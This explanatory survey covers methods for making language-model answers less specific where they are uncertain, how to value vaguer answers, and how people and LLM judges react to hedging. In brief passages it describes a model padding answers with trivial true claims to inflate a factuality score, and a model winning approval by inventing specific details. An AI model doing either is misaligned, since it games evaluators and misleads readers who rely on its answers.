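Selective abstraction requires many more model calls than an ordinary answer. Goren and colleagues measured the extra time this took on ten biographies and compared it with the time the models needed when set to reason for longer.

| Model and setting | Unsupported claims | Retained information | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low reasoning effort | 81% | 100% | 109 |
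| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 79% | 100% | 231 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort, threshold 20 | 76% | 92% | 281 |
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort, threshold 80 | 64% | 76% | 281 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low reasoning effort | 92% | 100% | 9 |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 80% | 100% | 89 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, threshold 20 | 80% | 63% | 80 |
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, threshold 80 | 64% | 36% | 80 |

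For gpt-oss-120b, longer reasoning hardly reduced errors, while editing reduced them much more and took only a little longer. For gpt-oss-20b, longer reasoning did as well as editing with a threshold of 20, took about the same time, and required no deletions. Editing was better only at higher thresholds, where the text lost more than half its information. Combining the two might work better than either, but the comparison doesn't include that.

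The times also understate the computation, because the ladders for different claims ran in parallel. Ten biographies are too few to show how the drawbacks and benefits compare in general.

Rebuilding the text can also introduce errors. In 500 rebuilt answers, language models acting as judges found that about 96% of the selected claims survived in full and only 46 of more than 24,000 were distorted. The judges checked for lost or altered claims, but not for added ones. The strictest version of the Marburg text says that infection through bodily fluids highlights "direct human-to-human contact". The original described contact with infected animal blood and tissue and drew no such conclusion.

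### Choosing the threshold

To meet a target error rate, the developer chooses the threshold as in the birth-year example of conformal prediction, with claims in place of people:

1. Collect answers to a set of calibration prompts, split them into claims and write a ladder for each claim.
2. Check which versions of each claim are true.
3. Give each claim a score, which is the lowest threshold at which the method would select a true version. A claim that is true as first written has a score of 0.
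4. Sort the scores and pick the threshold with the same rank formula as before, where α is now the target error rate.

If "born in Warsaw" and "born in Poland" were both false for the subject of a biography but "born in Europe" were true, the claim's score would be the threshold at which the method switches to "born in Europe".

Goren and colleagues repeated this 100 times for each model and benchmark, using 30% of the prompts for calibration each time. The average error rate on the remaining prompts was close to the target, though the rate varied somewhat between repetitions.

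The target error rate applies to individual claims, so with a target of 10%, a biography with 50 claims may have about five false ones. Mohri and Hashimoto's guarantee for whole texts is much stricter. A developer could reasonably prefer the looser target for long texts, where requiring zero errors would remove or weaken most of the content.

The proof assumes that calibration claims and new claims are exchangeable, but claims about the same person tend to be right or wrong together, which affects how far the true error rate may be from the target. Thirty per cent of the biography prompts is 55 people, or about 2,750 claims at 50 per person. With a 10% target, the standard deviation of the true error rate is between about 0.6 percentage points, which assumes that all the claims are independent, and about 4 points, which assumes that all the claims about each person are right or wrong together,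 leaving only 55 independent cases.

The scoring rule also assumes that a true claim stays true as it moves up the ladder. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this assumption by requiring an output to be correct at every higher level of caution too. In the hand check of the ladders, 22 of 582 steps didn't follow from the step before, so the assumption occasionally fails. The effect is probably small, but a developer could remove it by adopting Mohri and Hashimoto's stricter rule.

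*Compositional selective specificity*, another method from 2026, also chooses a level of detail for each claim. It splits a finished answer into claims, proposes less specific versions of each, and keeps the most specific version that a calibrated estimate of support appears to justify. Its developers intended it for software agents, which can act on claims kept in full detail and send weakened or omitted ones to a new search, a stronger checker or a person.

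On all 2,280 LongFact prompts with GPT-5.4, the method raised the score from 0.846 to 0.913. This score rewards supported detail and penalises unsupported claims. A selector given perfect information about which versions were supported would have scored 0.936. The uncalibrated estimates were too cautious. With them, the method kept 86% of the original specificity, compared with 94% after calibration, and about 99% of claims were supported in both cases.

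The original answers in these tests were much more accurate than the gpt-oss biographies, so the results show what the method does when few claims need changing. Tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, used only 140 examples for each model. The developers also acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee on its error rate and leave one for later work. Selective abstraction's threshold procedure offers more in this respect, despite its weaknesses.

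### When one claim depends on another

Editing claims separately can leave a sentence that refers to something no longer in the text. "The film won him an award" makes little sense if the sentence introducing the film has been removed. In ten biographies by gpt-oss-120b, containing 619 claims, Goren and colleagues found 114 links in which one claim needed another to be understood. In 15 of these links, at some threshold, a claim stayed unchanged while the claim it depended on was weakened or removed, and in 4 cases the remaining claim became unclear. The researchers suggest that the problem is rare partly because the model rates claims in the context of the full answer, so related claims tend to get similar ratings.

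In a mathematical argument, the truth of a claim, as well as its clarity, can depend on earlier claims. Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, give the example of the proof that √2 is irrational. The proof assumes that √2 = p/q for whole numbers p and q. It follows that p² = 2q², so p² is even. Without the equation, a reader has no reason to accept that p² is even. For this reason, *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* holds that treating claims separately is adequate for recall tasks such as biographies but fails for reasoning.

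*Coherent factuality*, a standard from 2025, requires every claim in a text to be correct and its supporting steps to be present. The method for meeting it represents an answer as a graph, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that depend on it. For every possible threshold, the method removes claims that are too risky, then any claim that depends on a removed one. Conformal prediction chooses the threshold using calibration problems whose answers have been filtered in both steps.

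If a developer chose the threshold for single claims and only then deleted the unsupported steps, the second round of deletions would make the output more cautious than the developer asked for. Calibrating the two together avoids this. On GPT-4's answers to competition mathematics problems, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping nearly 80% of the claims.

*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to make the dependency graph. It prompts the model to fill in a table with a row and a column for each claim, marking which claims depend on which, including dependencies that the answer leaves implicit. When the developers of coherent factuality tried to make such graphs for biographies, the results were nonsensical and contained loops, because most facts about a person don't follow from one another.

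Meeting a stricter target means removing more true claims. According to Hittesdorf and colleagues, coherent factuality with its original confidence scores removes up to 60% of true claims when the permitted error rate is below 10%. The scores combine how often a claim appears in other samples with how often the claims that depend on it appear. Removing an early step can also remove the later steps that depend on it. If each step in a seven-step solution relies on the one before, removing step 3 leaves only the first two.

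Hittesdorf and colleagues therefore train the confidence score to keep as many true claims as possible. Training requires small changes in a score to have gradual effects, but a threshold either keeps a claim or removes it. During training, they replace the threshold with a smooth approximation that counts claims with scores near the threshold as partly kept. For new problems, they use the trained score in the original procedure with its sharp threshold, which preserves the guarantee. The number of true claims kept rose by up to 141% on mathematics problems and up to 61% on a mixed set of reasoning and knowledge questions.

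### Removing a premise or only weakening it

Coherent factuality removes every claim that depends on a missing step. Weakening a doubtful step instead of removing it can preserve more. Any conclusion that follows from the other claims alone still follows when the weakened step is added, and any conclusion that follows with the weakened step also follows with the original one. Weakening a step therefore preserves at least as many conclusions as removing it, though it may not preserve the original conclusion.

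In Mohri and Hashimoto's example of i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, removing the false middle step left the sum unfinished. If the model had weakened the step to "i⁻²⁵ is either i or −i", which is true, the sum would have been either 3i or i. This answer is less specific, but it includes the correct value, i, and rules out every number except 3i.

Some conclusions still hold when the claims they depend on are made less specific. If a text says that Einstein was born on 14 March 1879 and died on 18 April 1955, it follows that he lived to 76 and that he was an adult when the First World War began. If the text gives only the year of birth, he could have died at 75 or 76, so his age must become less specific too, but the conclusion about the war still holds. If the text omits his birth date altogether, neither conclusion follows.

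Which detail the model weakens therefore matters. In the proof about √2, "p² is twice a whole number" is weaker than "p² = 2q²" but still shows that p² is even. "p² is a multiple of q²" is also weaker, but it doesn't show that p² is even. Selective abstraction weakens the detail the model is least sure of, whether or not later claims depend on it.

It also leaves dependent claims at their original level of detail if their own ratings are high enough. With a threshold of 75, Cukor's date of birth became "the 1890s", but the text still said that he died on 11 August 1993 at the age of 94. This implies that he was born between August 1898 and August 1899, a much narrower range than the 1890s. The age and the date of death are also false, since he died in January 1983 at 83.

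To weaken premises coherently, a method would have to revise every claim that depends on them, in order, and then check the finished text. Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem would still allow a guarantee for such a method, but calibration would take considerably more work because annotators would have to judge the revised conclusions at each level of caution.

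## How much a less specific answer is worth

Weakening a claim makes it more likely to be true but removes detail. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how useful the detail was. A factuality score doesn't measure that, since any model can reach 100% by giving answers with no substance.

A model can also raise its factuality score without removing any errors. Suppose six of the ten claims in a biography are true. If the model adds ten claims such as "she was a person" and "she lived on Earth", 16 of 20 claims are true, and factuality rises from 60% to 80%. *Core* (2024), an earlier paper by a group including Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, found that popular metrics of this kind often gave high scores to obvious or repetitive text. The group added a step that selects informative claims for checking, which made several metrics harder to inflate. They thought this mattered most where models can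 be optimised against the metric, since padding is then an easy way to raise the score.

A filter can exclude "she was a person", but measuring how much better "born in Kyiv" is than "born in Ukraine" requires a number for each claim.

### Three measures with one formula behind them

Suppose a reader considers N possibilities equally likely before reading an answer, and the answer rules out all but k of them. The probability of the answer was then k/N. Jiang and colleagues use the negative logarithm of this probability as a surprise score, which here is log(N/k).

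Goren and colleagues measure how far a claim narrows down the entities it could describe:

information = 1 − log k / log N = log(N/k) / log N.

A claim about a person scores log(N/k) / log N, where N is the number of people in Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, and k is the number of them who fit the claim. Of the 12,352,844 people counted, 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. Using natural logarithms, log N is 16.33, and log(N/k) is 6.41 for London and 4.51 for England, so the scores are 0.39 and 0.28. Scores range from 0 for a claim that fits everyone to 1 for a claim that fits exactly one person.

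Ellinger and Groh instead compare an answer with the most detailed one available. Their *normalised gain* is

gain = log(initial possibilities / remaining possibilities) / log(initial possibilities / possibilities left by the finest answer).

For dates, the calculation starts from a window of 1,000 years, and the most specific answer is a day. A correct year is therefore worth log(1,000)/log(365,000) = 6.91/12.81, or 0.54 of a correct day. For places, the calculation starts from the 1,092 cities in the data on prominent people. Knowing the country typically narrows these to 32, so a correct country is worth log(1,092/32)/log(1,092), or about 0.50 of a correct city.

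| Date | Gain | Place | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 0.18 | Continent | 0.18 |
| Decade | 0.36 | Country | 0.50 |
| Year | 0.54 | Region | 0.80 |
| Month | 0.73 | City | 1 |
| Day | 1 | | |

When all possibilities are equally likely, the three measures differ only in what they count and what they divide by, but these choices affect how much a less specific answer is worth. Answering "England" instead of "London" keeps 70% of the score in Goren and colleagues' measure (4.51/6.41), but naming the country instead of the city keeps only about half in Ellinger and Groh's.

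### Where the measures fail

The surprise measure usefully subtracts what the question already reveals. "The book was written by an author" is nearly certain for anyone who has just asked who wrote it, so it should score close to zero. But the score depends on another model's probability estimates. These may be inconsistent, in which case a broader claim could score higher than a narrower one that implies it. The measure also has no maximum, so a score of 4.5 doesn't show how much was lost by not giving a full answer, which might have scored 5 or 15.

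Goren and colleagues' measure has a maximum, but a complete answer's score still depends on how rare the fact is. If Wikidata listed 100 people born in a certain village, naming the village would score 0.72, nearly twice as much as "born in London", though both answers are complete. They score a text by adding up the information in its distinct claims, so overlapping claims can count twice. "Born in London" and "born in England" would together score 0.67, although the second adds nothing to the first.

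The counts are also rough. Goren and colleagues acknowledge that real entities aren't equally likely, and they use Wikidata because nobody has verified counts for most claims. To check Wikidata, they had an AI agent with web access estimate the counts for 500 claims. Only about half of the scores based on its estimates were within 0.05 of the Wikidata scores, and the average difference was 0.135, which is larger than the difference between the scores for London and England. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.75, so the measure is much safer for comparing averages over thousands of claims than for choosing between two versions of one claim.

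A person who estimated the counts for 100 of these claims also differed from Wikidata, by 0.113 on average, but differed from the AI agent by only 0.003. Independent estimates of how many people fit a description would rarely be so close, so the person and the agent probably relied on many of the same sources, and the human check adds less evidence than it seems to.

Ellinger and Groh's measure needs no such counts for dates, but it needs a starting window of possible years. For a reader who already knows that Einstein lived in the last 200 years, a correct year is worth 0.47 and a correct century only 0.06. With a window of 5,000 years, they would be worth 0.59 and 0.27. The reader's prior knowledge therefore affects the value of a century much more than the value of a year.

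Another questionable assumption behind the logarithm is that halving the possibilities is always worth the same. Narrowing a month to a day adds 0.27 to the score, while narrowing a century to a decade adds only 0.18, even though the decade would usually matter more in a history essay. The values for places are also averages, so "Luxembourg" and "the United States" both score 0.50, although "Luxembourg" nearly identifies the city.

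Yona and colleagues had used a simpler measure for GRANOLA QA, their test with several correct answers to each question. An answer that matches position i on the list, counting from the most specific, earns

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where λ is a number that the tester chooses. With λ = 0.5, the first three answers earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37. For the actress Fiona Lewis's birthplace, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England, so "England" earns 0.37. If the list had omitted Essex, "England" would have earned 0.61 without becoming any more informative. The lists also contain some empty answers. In the manual check, 6% of the examples had this problem, such as "a music label" as an answer to the question of which music label represents a singer.

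None of the four formulas takes into account what the reader will use the answer for. Someone choosing a birthday present needs the day and month but not the year, yet the scale of dates does not include "14 March". Goren and colleagues accept that medical or legal uses would need their own definitions of information. The general measures are best understood as defaults for when the purpose is unknown.

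### Naming the city, naming the country or declining

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of naming a person's birthplace correctly and an 85% chance of naming the right country. A correct city is worth 1 and a correct country 0.5, and any error costs 1. The expected scores are

- city: 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2
- country: 0.85 × 0.5 − 0.15 × 1 = 0.275
- silence: 0.

The model should name the country. But if an error loses 3 points, naming the city has an expected score of 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4 and naming the country has one of 0.425 − 0.45 = −0.025, so the model should decline to answer. The table also includes a model that is 60% sure of the city.

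| Cost of an error | City, 40% sure | City, 60% sure | Country, 85% sure | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.425 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.40 | −0.60 | −0.025 | 0 |

In general, an answer with probability p of being right and value v has an expected score of

pv − (1 − p)L,

where L is the cost of an error. It beats silence when

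L < pv/(1 − p).

When v = 1, this is equivalent to the break-even rule for abstention. Naming the country is better than abstaining as long as the penalty for an error is below 0.425/0.15, or 2.83. For the city, the limit is 0.67 at 40% confidence and 1.5 at 60%.

Let p₁ and v₁ be the probability and value of the city, and p₂ and v₂ those of the country. Since the country is more likely to be right, it beats the city when

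L > (p₁v₁ − p₂v₂)/(p₂ − p₁).

At 60% confidence in the city, the threshold is 0.175/0.25 = 0.7. The model should name the city if the penalty for an error is below 0.7, name the country if it is between 0.7 and 2.83, and decline if it is higher. At 40% confidence, the threshold is negative, so naming the country is better than naming the city even when there is no penalty for errors.

A less specific answer is the best choice at some error penalty only if it remains better than declining up to a higher penalty than the specific answer does. If a correct country were worth just 0.2, naming the country would be better than declining only when the penalty was below 0.17/0.15, or 1.13, while the limit for naming the city is 1.5. The model that is 60% sure of the city should then name it when the penalty is below 1.5 and otherwise decline, so it should never name the country.

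The choice of measure can therefore change the decision even when the model's knowledge stays the same. When the penalty for an error is 3 and the country is worth 0.5 of the city, naming the country scores −0.025, so the model should decline. If the country is worth 0.7 of the city, as England is of London by Goren and colleagues' measure, naming it scores 0.145, so the model should name it.

When the model doesn't have the value of L or v, it can again leave the decision to the reader by adding a confidence marker. If the answer is "Germany, 85% sure", a reader who loses 1 from an error can use it, and one who loses 3 can ignore it.

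These calculations penalize all errors equally, as Ellinger and Groh do in their main score. They note that a fixed penalty does not reflect differences between contexts. It also does not reflect differences between errors. For Einstein's birth date, "10 March 1879" and "10 March 1650" both lose a full point, although someone who needs only the year can safely use the first.

### How the price of an error changes the winner

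The penalty for errors also affects which model scores better in experiments. Ellinger and Groh had trained models to give suitably broad answers. When they rescored the models with no penalty for errors, the winner changed in four of the eight comparisons between an original model and its trained version.

| Model and subject | No penalty: original / trained | Penalty of 1: original / trained | Training pays if an error costs more than |
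|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, dates | 59 / 57 | 20 / 38 | 0.10 |
| LFM, places | 31 / 18 | −34 / 10 | 0.23 |
| Qwen, places | 40 / 30 | −19 / 12 | 0.24 |
| Ministral, places | 44 / 11 | −12 / 5 | 0.66 |

The last column follows from the scores, since the difference between a model's scores under the two penalties gives its share of errors. On places, for example, training reduced Qwen's information by 10 points and removed about 42 errors per 100 questions, so the training is worthwhile only if the penalty for each error is at least 0.24.

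Training Qwen and LFM is worthwhile for almost anyone who minds errors at all. The case for training Ministral is weaker, because it lost a lot of information by declining most of the questions about places. GRANOLA's measure scores both errors and declined answers as zero, so it would not have shown any of these benefits.

### When "an author" beats every model

Ranking outcomes avoids the need to choose numbers. Ellinger and Groh's rule for new types of question ranks right answers first and errors last. If two answers are right, the more specific one ranks higher.

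To see what this rule rewards, they added an opponent that needs no knowledge and gives the same reply to every question of a given type: a book "was written by an author", a person "was married to someone", a company "is owned by an entity", and a musician "is represented by a record label". They counted all of these replies as correct, so a model wins only if its answer is correct and more specific. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model won and lost. Most of the rest were ties.

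| Model | Original: won / lost | Trained: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| LFM | 7 / 93 | 33 / 62 |
| Ministral | 12 / 88 | 34 / 64 |
| Qwen | 20 / 80 | 33 / 48 |
| Gemma | 25 / 75 | 32 / 64 |

The fixed replies won more often than they lost against every model, before and after training. Always answering "I don't know" did almost as well under the same rule, beating every version except the trained Qwen and the original Gemma.

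This is partly a fault of the rule, which counts every avoided error as one win, however little information the winning answer contains. "An author" therefore wins whenever the model makes a mistake or declines. A score based on information would give "an author" about zero, the same as declining to answer.

The models don't do well by that standard either. The trained Qwen gave a right and informative answer to 33% of the questions and a wrong answer to 44%. This is better than not answering at all only if an error does less than about three quarters as much harm as an informative right answer does good. For Gemma, that limit fell from slightly above 1 before training to about a half afterwards, because training replaced so many of its abstentions with errors.

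The comparison also shows that the accuracy reported earlier, which accepts broader answers, overstated the useful part of Qwen's improvement by more than a factor of two. Qwen's accuracy on these questions rose from 20% to 53% with training, a gain of 33 percentage points, but its wins over the fixed replies rose by only 13 points. The other 20 points came from answers that were right but no more specific than "an author". For LFM, 26 of the 32 points gained came from informative answers.

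### What judges found more useful

Another way to value detail is to ask which of two answers someone would prefer. Goren and colleagues compared 100 answers edited by selective abstraction with the unedited versions, at confidence thresholds from 50 to 90. Three runs of GPT-5.6 Sol judged each pair from the asker's point of view, with no labels showing which version was edited and with web search to check facts. The majority verdict favored the edited answer in 58 cases and the unedited one in 21, and rated the two equally useful in the other 21.

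The edited version won 18 comparisons and lost none for gpt-oss-120b, but won only 3 and lost 12 for GPT-5.2. In many of those 12 losses, both versions were about equally correct, so the editing had removed detail without preventing an error that mattered to the judges.

This fits the formula for the expected score. Weakening a claim that is very likely to be true can barely raise its probability of being right, so the loss in value outweighs the gain. On biographies, GPT-5.2 gained the most of the five models, in percentage terms, from weakening claims instead of deleting them. But when a model makes few errors, leaving its text unchanged can be better than either.

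Each model had only 20 pairs, and the judge was a language model. A person who rated 30 of the pairs agreed with the majority on 25. That agreement supports the overall preference, but 30 pairs are too few to confirm the results for each model.

### How developers rank the outcomes

Developers have also stated preferences of their own. The first version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, a document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranked five outcomes in May 2024, from best to worst:

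1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

Ordinary test grading conflicts with this ranking because it gives zero for both a wrong answer and no answer. The ranking alone doesn't determine which reply a model should give, since the model has to choose before anyone knows whether its answer is right. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −0.5 and a confident wrong answer −1. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.4 for a confident answer and 0.34 for a hedged one, so it should answer confidently. If hedged and confident wrong answers are worth −2 and −6 instead, the ranking is the same, but the expected scores fall to −1.1 for a confident answer and −0.11 for a hedged one, so the model should decline.

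The ranking also has no separate place for a less specific answer. If "in 1879" counts as a hedged right answer, it correctly ranks above declining to answer, but "at some time in the last thousand years" ranks above declining too. The same weakness allowed "an author" to win.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes qualities of honest speech but doesn't rank these outcomes. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty and convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Claude should also generally avoid being deliberately vague, though openly declining to answer need not be vague.

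That advice is about evasion, but it is also relevant to less specific answers. An answer such as "In 1879, though I'm not sure of the exact date" would meet both requests.

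## What readers do with hedged answers

A confidence marker leaves the reader to decide whether to rely on the answer. This helps if the reader infers about as much confidence from the words as the model had, and can do something useful when that confidence is low, such as checking the answer. Experiments have found problems with both conditions.

### How much confidence a phrase conveys

In 1951, an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled in 1964 that he had meant about a 65% chance, while officials who read the estimate had assumed a much lower one. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

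Small changes in wording can also have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often people relied on a trivia answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
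| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "It's most likely" | 84% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But hardly anyone relied on an answer that followed "I'm not sure, maybe", so the phrase had nearly the same effect as declining to answer. "I'm not sure" was also the most common expression of doubt from the chat models in the study. A model that uses it for an answer with a 40% chance of being right makes that answer sound almost worthless.

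*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read answers and explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The readers' estimates had an AUROC of about 0.6, slightly better than chance.

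Readers also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy, which the choice of questions may partly explain. The researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Readers used to better answers would expect higher accuracy.

A further 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "sure", so they understood which phrases expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when explanations were longer, although the extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If readers respond to detail as they do to length, removing doubtful details could make them trust a text less, even though it has become more reliable.

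These markers were unrelated to the models' confidence. To estimate the effect of markers that did reflect it, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' confidence was closer to the models' accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This is a simulation, since no participant used a model whose markers always matched its confidence. People using such a model might learn to rely on the markers more.

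### Better beliefs don't always improve decisions

Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also had to choose an answer themselves. Matching the markers to the model's confidence didn't make their choices more accurate. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and when they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues explain that the participants lacked the knowledge to improve on the model's answers.

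In a September 2023 experiment, 404 American crowd workers answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from an AI system that was right on only four of the questions. In two of these groups, half of the AI's answers included a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems").

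| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 81% | 64% |
| First-person hedges on half | 75% | 73% |
| Impersonal hedges on half | 78% | 68% |
| No AI | 58% | 74% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced readers' agreement with the AI and increased their accuracy, compared with unhedged answers. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance. First-person hedges had much less effect here than in the trivia experiment, and readers who saw them still gave the same answer as the AI 73% of the time. One likely reason is that the medical answers also included an explanation and links to sources, so readers had more than an opening phrase to judge by.

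The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. People in the first-person group were right about equally often on hedged questions (76%) and unhedged ones (74%). The hedges seem to have made readers more careful in general, which is useful when the AI is wrong half the time. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same caution could easily do more harm than good.

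*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tests how much the placement of hedges matters. People worked with an AI and could accept or reject its contribution at each turn. In one condition, the researchers put hedges on exactly the turns where the AI was wrong. In another, the model's own uncertainty determined the hedges, and 69% of them were on turns where the AI was wrong. The table compares how often people accepted the same turns with and without hedges.

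| Source of the hedge | Turn | Accepted without hedge | Accepted with hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Wrong | 59% | 34% |
| Model's own uncertainty | Wrong | 57% | 41% |
| Model's own uncertainty | Right | 87% | 49% |

Perfect hedges clearly reduced people's acceptance of wrong turns, with little effect on their acceptance of right ones. Of every 100 turns that the model itself hedged, 69 are wrong and 31 are right. According to the table, hedging these turns reduces the number of wrong ones that people accept by 11, from about 39 to 28, but also reduces the number of right ones they accept by 12, from about 27 to 15.

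This estimate is rough because the drop in acceptance of wrong turns was not statistically significant for the model's own hedges. But it shows that hedging markers, as with abstention, work poorly when a model is bad at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Showing where the doubt lies

An obvious improvement on a single marker is to mark the parts of an answer separately. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people and eight difficult medical questions, again with an AI that was right on half of them. Everyone read the same answers by GPT-4o mini. One group saw no measure of uncertainty, and the others saw one of three displays:

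- a single score for the whole answer
- a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model was less certain.

None of the displays reliably made people's answers more accurate. The shaded words, which gave the most detail about where the doubt lay, made people agree with the AI more. The other two displays didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw scores for each step also did less of their own checking, such as searching the web or opening the links provided.

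Shading a few words may have suggested that the rest of the answer was safe. The scores were also imperfect, since Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately kept the overconfidence that current methods often show when a model is wrong. But each display had a different design and measured uncertainty differently, so the experiment can't show whether the level of detail caused the differences. It does show that more detailed information about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make readers more cautious.

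### Narrow and wrong, or wide and right

Readers don't have to interpret hedging markers when an answer is simply less specific, but they may not want such an answer. Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster found in 1995 that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. For someone born in 1879, for example, a person might prefer the estimate "1880 to 1882" to "between 1500 and 2000", although only the second includes the correct year.

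Preferring the narrow estimate can be sensible, because it is within three years of the right date and the wide one hardly helps. A factuality score counts the narrow estimate as false and the wide one as true, so it can rank answers in the opposite order from a reasonable reader. But a reader who doesn't know the truth can see only that one estimate is narrower, so a model could win approval by inventing details.

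Goren and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol compare answers edited by selective abstraction with the originals. The edited answers won more often than they lost, and heavier editing didn't weaken this preference. At a confidence threshold of 50, the edited answer won 12 comparisons, lost 4 and tied 9. At a threshold of 90, it won 17, lost 6 and tied 2. With only 25 pairs at each threshold, the comparison could have missed a moderate change.

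The judgements were fairly consistent. All three runs of the judge model agreed on 67 of the 100 pairs. The person who rated 30 pairs agreed with individual runs on 23 to 26 of them, about as often as the runs agreed with each other. However, Goren and colleagues don't report how often this person preferred each kind of answer.

The result doesn't contradict Yaniv and Foster, because the judges could check facts on the web. A judge who discovers that an exact date is false has a good reason to prefer an answer that gives only the year, while a reader who doesn't check sees only that one answer has more detail. The study is therefore evidence about which answer better serves a well-informed reader, but not about which one ordinary readers would choose or how they would use it.

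Some edits would disappoint almost anyone. In an example from Goren and colleagues, a user asks why a friend hasn't replied for three days after a small argument. The original answer suggests that the friend might be upset, unsure how to respond, overwhelmed or busy. At a threshold of 75, this becomes "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion." The original already presented its suggestions as possibilities, so making them less specific removed useful ideas without correcting any claim.

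### Would silence have worked as well?

None of these experiments had people make the same decisions with each of the three kinds of response: an abstention, an answer with an uncertainty marker, and a less specific answer. Band and colleagues' tests with human readers compared only different ways of writing an answer. Claims that one kind of response leads to better decisions therefore rest mostly on separate studies with different tasks.

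The medical experiment comes closest to comparing hedging with declining, because the group without AI was in the same position as users of a model that always declines. This group was right slightly more often than the group that saw first-person hedges (74% against 73%) and spent less time on each question (1.6 minutes against 2.1). So for an AI that is wrong half the time, declining to answer was at least as good as hedging.

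A more accurate AI would change the result. Compared with having no AI, a first-person hedged answer raised people's accuracy by about 11 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 13 points when it was wrong. If a is the AI's accuracy, hedged answers are better than silence when

11a > 13(1 − a),

which is true if a is above about 54%. Answers in the group without hedges raised accuracy by about 11 points when the AI was right but lowered it by about 32 points when it was wrong, so the AI would have to be right about 74% of the time to be better than silence. These break-even points assume that people would treat a more accurate AI in the same way, which is doubtful, but they show how a hedge can make a moderately reliable system worth using.

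The experiment couldn't include less specific answers because yes-or-no questions have no useful ones. A test of all three responses would need questions about quantities, dates or places, and a decision that a partial answer could help with.

### Automatic judges and reward models

Language models also read hedged answers, because developers use them as judges to grade other models. Lee and colleagues, in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), tested whether phrases such as "I'm not sure" affect the grades. They added these phrases to answers that people had already checked, without changing the content, and asked five judge models whether each answer matched a reference answer. The table shows how often the judges accepted 844 correct answers from GPT-4.

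| Judge | Accepted without marker | Accepted with a marker of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 48% |
| Llama 3 70B | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 77% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 74% |

Four of the five judges rejected more correct answers when the answers contained a marker of doubt. Expressions of certainty had a much smaller effect. Nine people also graded 100 answers, with three people for each version, and their accuracy barely changed, from 87.3% without markers to 87.0% with markers of doubt. These people also had the reference answers and were judging correctness, so the result doesn't show that people like hedged answers as much as unhedged ones.

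The bias can reverse a comparison between models. As a judge, Llama 3 70B chose GPT-4o's answers over those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 59% of cases. After Lee and colleagues added markers of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, the share fell to 23%. Part of the drop may be justified, since the markers didn't depend on GPT-4o's confidence and a needless hedge makes an answer worse. But this justification doesn't apply when a judge only has to compare an answer with a reference.

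All five judge models are now old. Larger models were generally less affected by the bias, so current ones may do better, but GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4 Turbo on these questions. Developers therefore can't assume that a more capable judge is free of the bias. Changing the prompt reduced it but didn't remove it.

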